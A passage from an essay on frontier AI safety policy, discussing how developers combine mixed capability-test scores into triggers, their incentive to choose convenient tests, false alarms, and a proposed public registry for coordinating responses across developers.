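The right verdict again depends on the threat. If an attacker needs only a working attack, using the average would understate the danger. Using the strongest result would probably produce a false trigger if the model has to carry out all four steps alone. The carry-over rule avoids both mistakes only because it postpones the decision. It still improves on comparing averages, which would have exempted Model J, at 52 against 53, from further testing.

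Pretraining loss would not help here. If the developer made both models from the same pretrained model and gave Model J more reinforcement learning in writing attacks, their pretraining losses would be identical.

### The incentive to choose a convenient test

Meeting a trigger can delay a release or take computing power away from other work, so the organisation that decides whether a model has met it usually benefits from deciding that it has not. If the organisation also chooses the tests, it can often get that result without breaking any rule, and even without meaning to.

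A very sensitive trigger can flag harmless models too often. If a developer releases six harmless models in a year and its rule has an independent 20% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false trigger that year is 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). After a few false triggers, the developer will have a good argument for loosening the rule, and critics will find it hard to tell whether the new rule is more accurate or just more convenient.

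*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) describes both pressures. False alarms damage a rule's credibility and lead to demands for weaker standards. Companies tend to resist precise triggers because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

These pressures favour rules with graded consequences. If an early warning leads only to more testing, a company has little reason to avoid it, and a false warning does little to discredit the policy. Rules about revising thresholds can also help. A developer could apply a new threshold only to models it has not yet begun to test, and publish its ruling on the next model under both the old and new wording. If Anthropic had done this when it reworded its threshold for novel weapons, readers would know whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the earlier version.

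Outside auditors reduce the conflict of interest only if they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. Having a regulator choose the auditor would remove that dependence, but the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a poor assessment.

### The coordination gap

Even if each developer had a stable trigger, they could still respond differently to the same danger. One might count Model J as dangerous because of its best result, while another might release a similar model because of its average result. Mengesha, writing mainly about what companies and governments do after prevention has failed, argues that safety policies are strong at controlling decisions inside one company but weak at coordinating several. In a crisis, people at different organisations may have to learn how the others make decisions while already responding to it.

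Mengesha supports the argument with experiments on climate cooperation in which players contribute money to keep their group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players don't know exactly where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate, because each expects too little from the others. Frontier developers also disagree about where danger begins and cannot tell what their rivals would do. But there are few of them, and they deal with each other repeatedly and can talk, so the result may apply to them only partly.

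The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps before an emergency. Companies could keep sensitive details from the public, and some might have to post a bond that they would lose if they didn't act when their own trigger was met.

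The registry could reveal differences between triggers if one of its scenarios used mixed test results like Model J's. Each developer would have to state how it judges the same scores, without the pressure of a pending release. Mengesha wants the filings to explain how an organisation turns signals into actions, which a list of thresholds would not show.

However, the bond could make the choice of tests matter more, because a developer that loses money when it fails to act on a trigger has another reason to choose tests on which its models will never meet the trigger. To prevent this, the registry would have to record each developer's tests, elicitation budget and method of combining scores along with the trigger.
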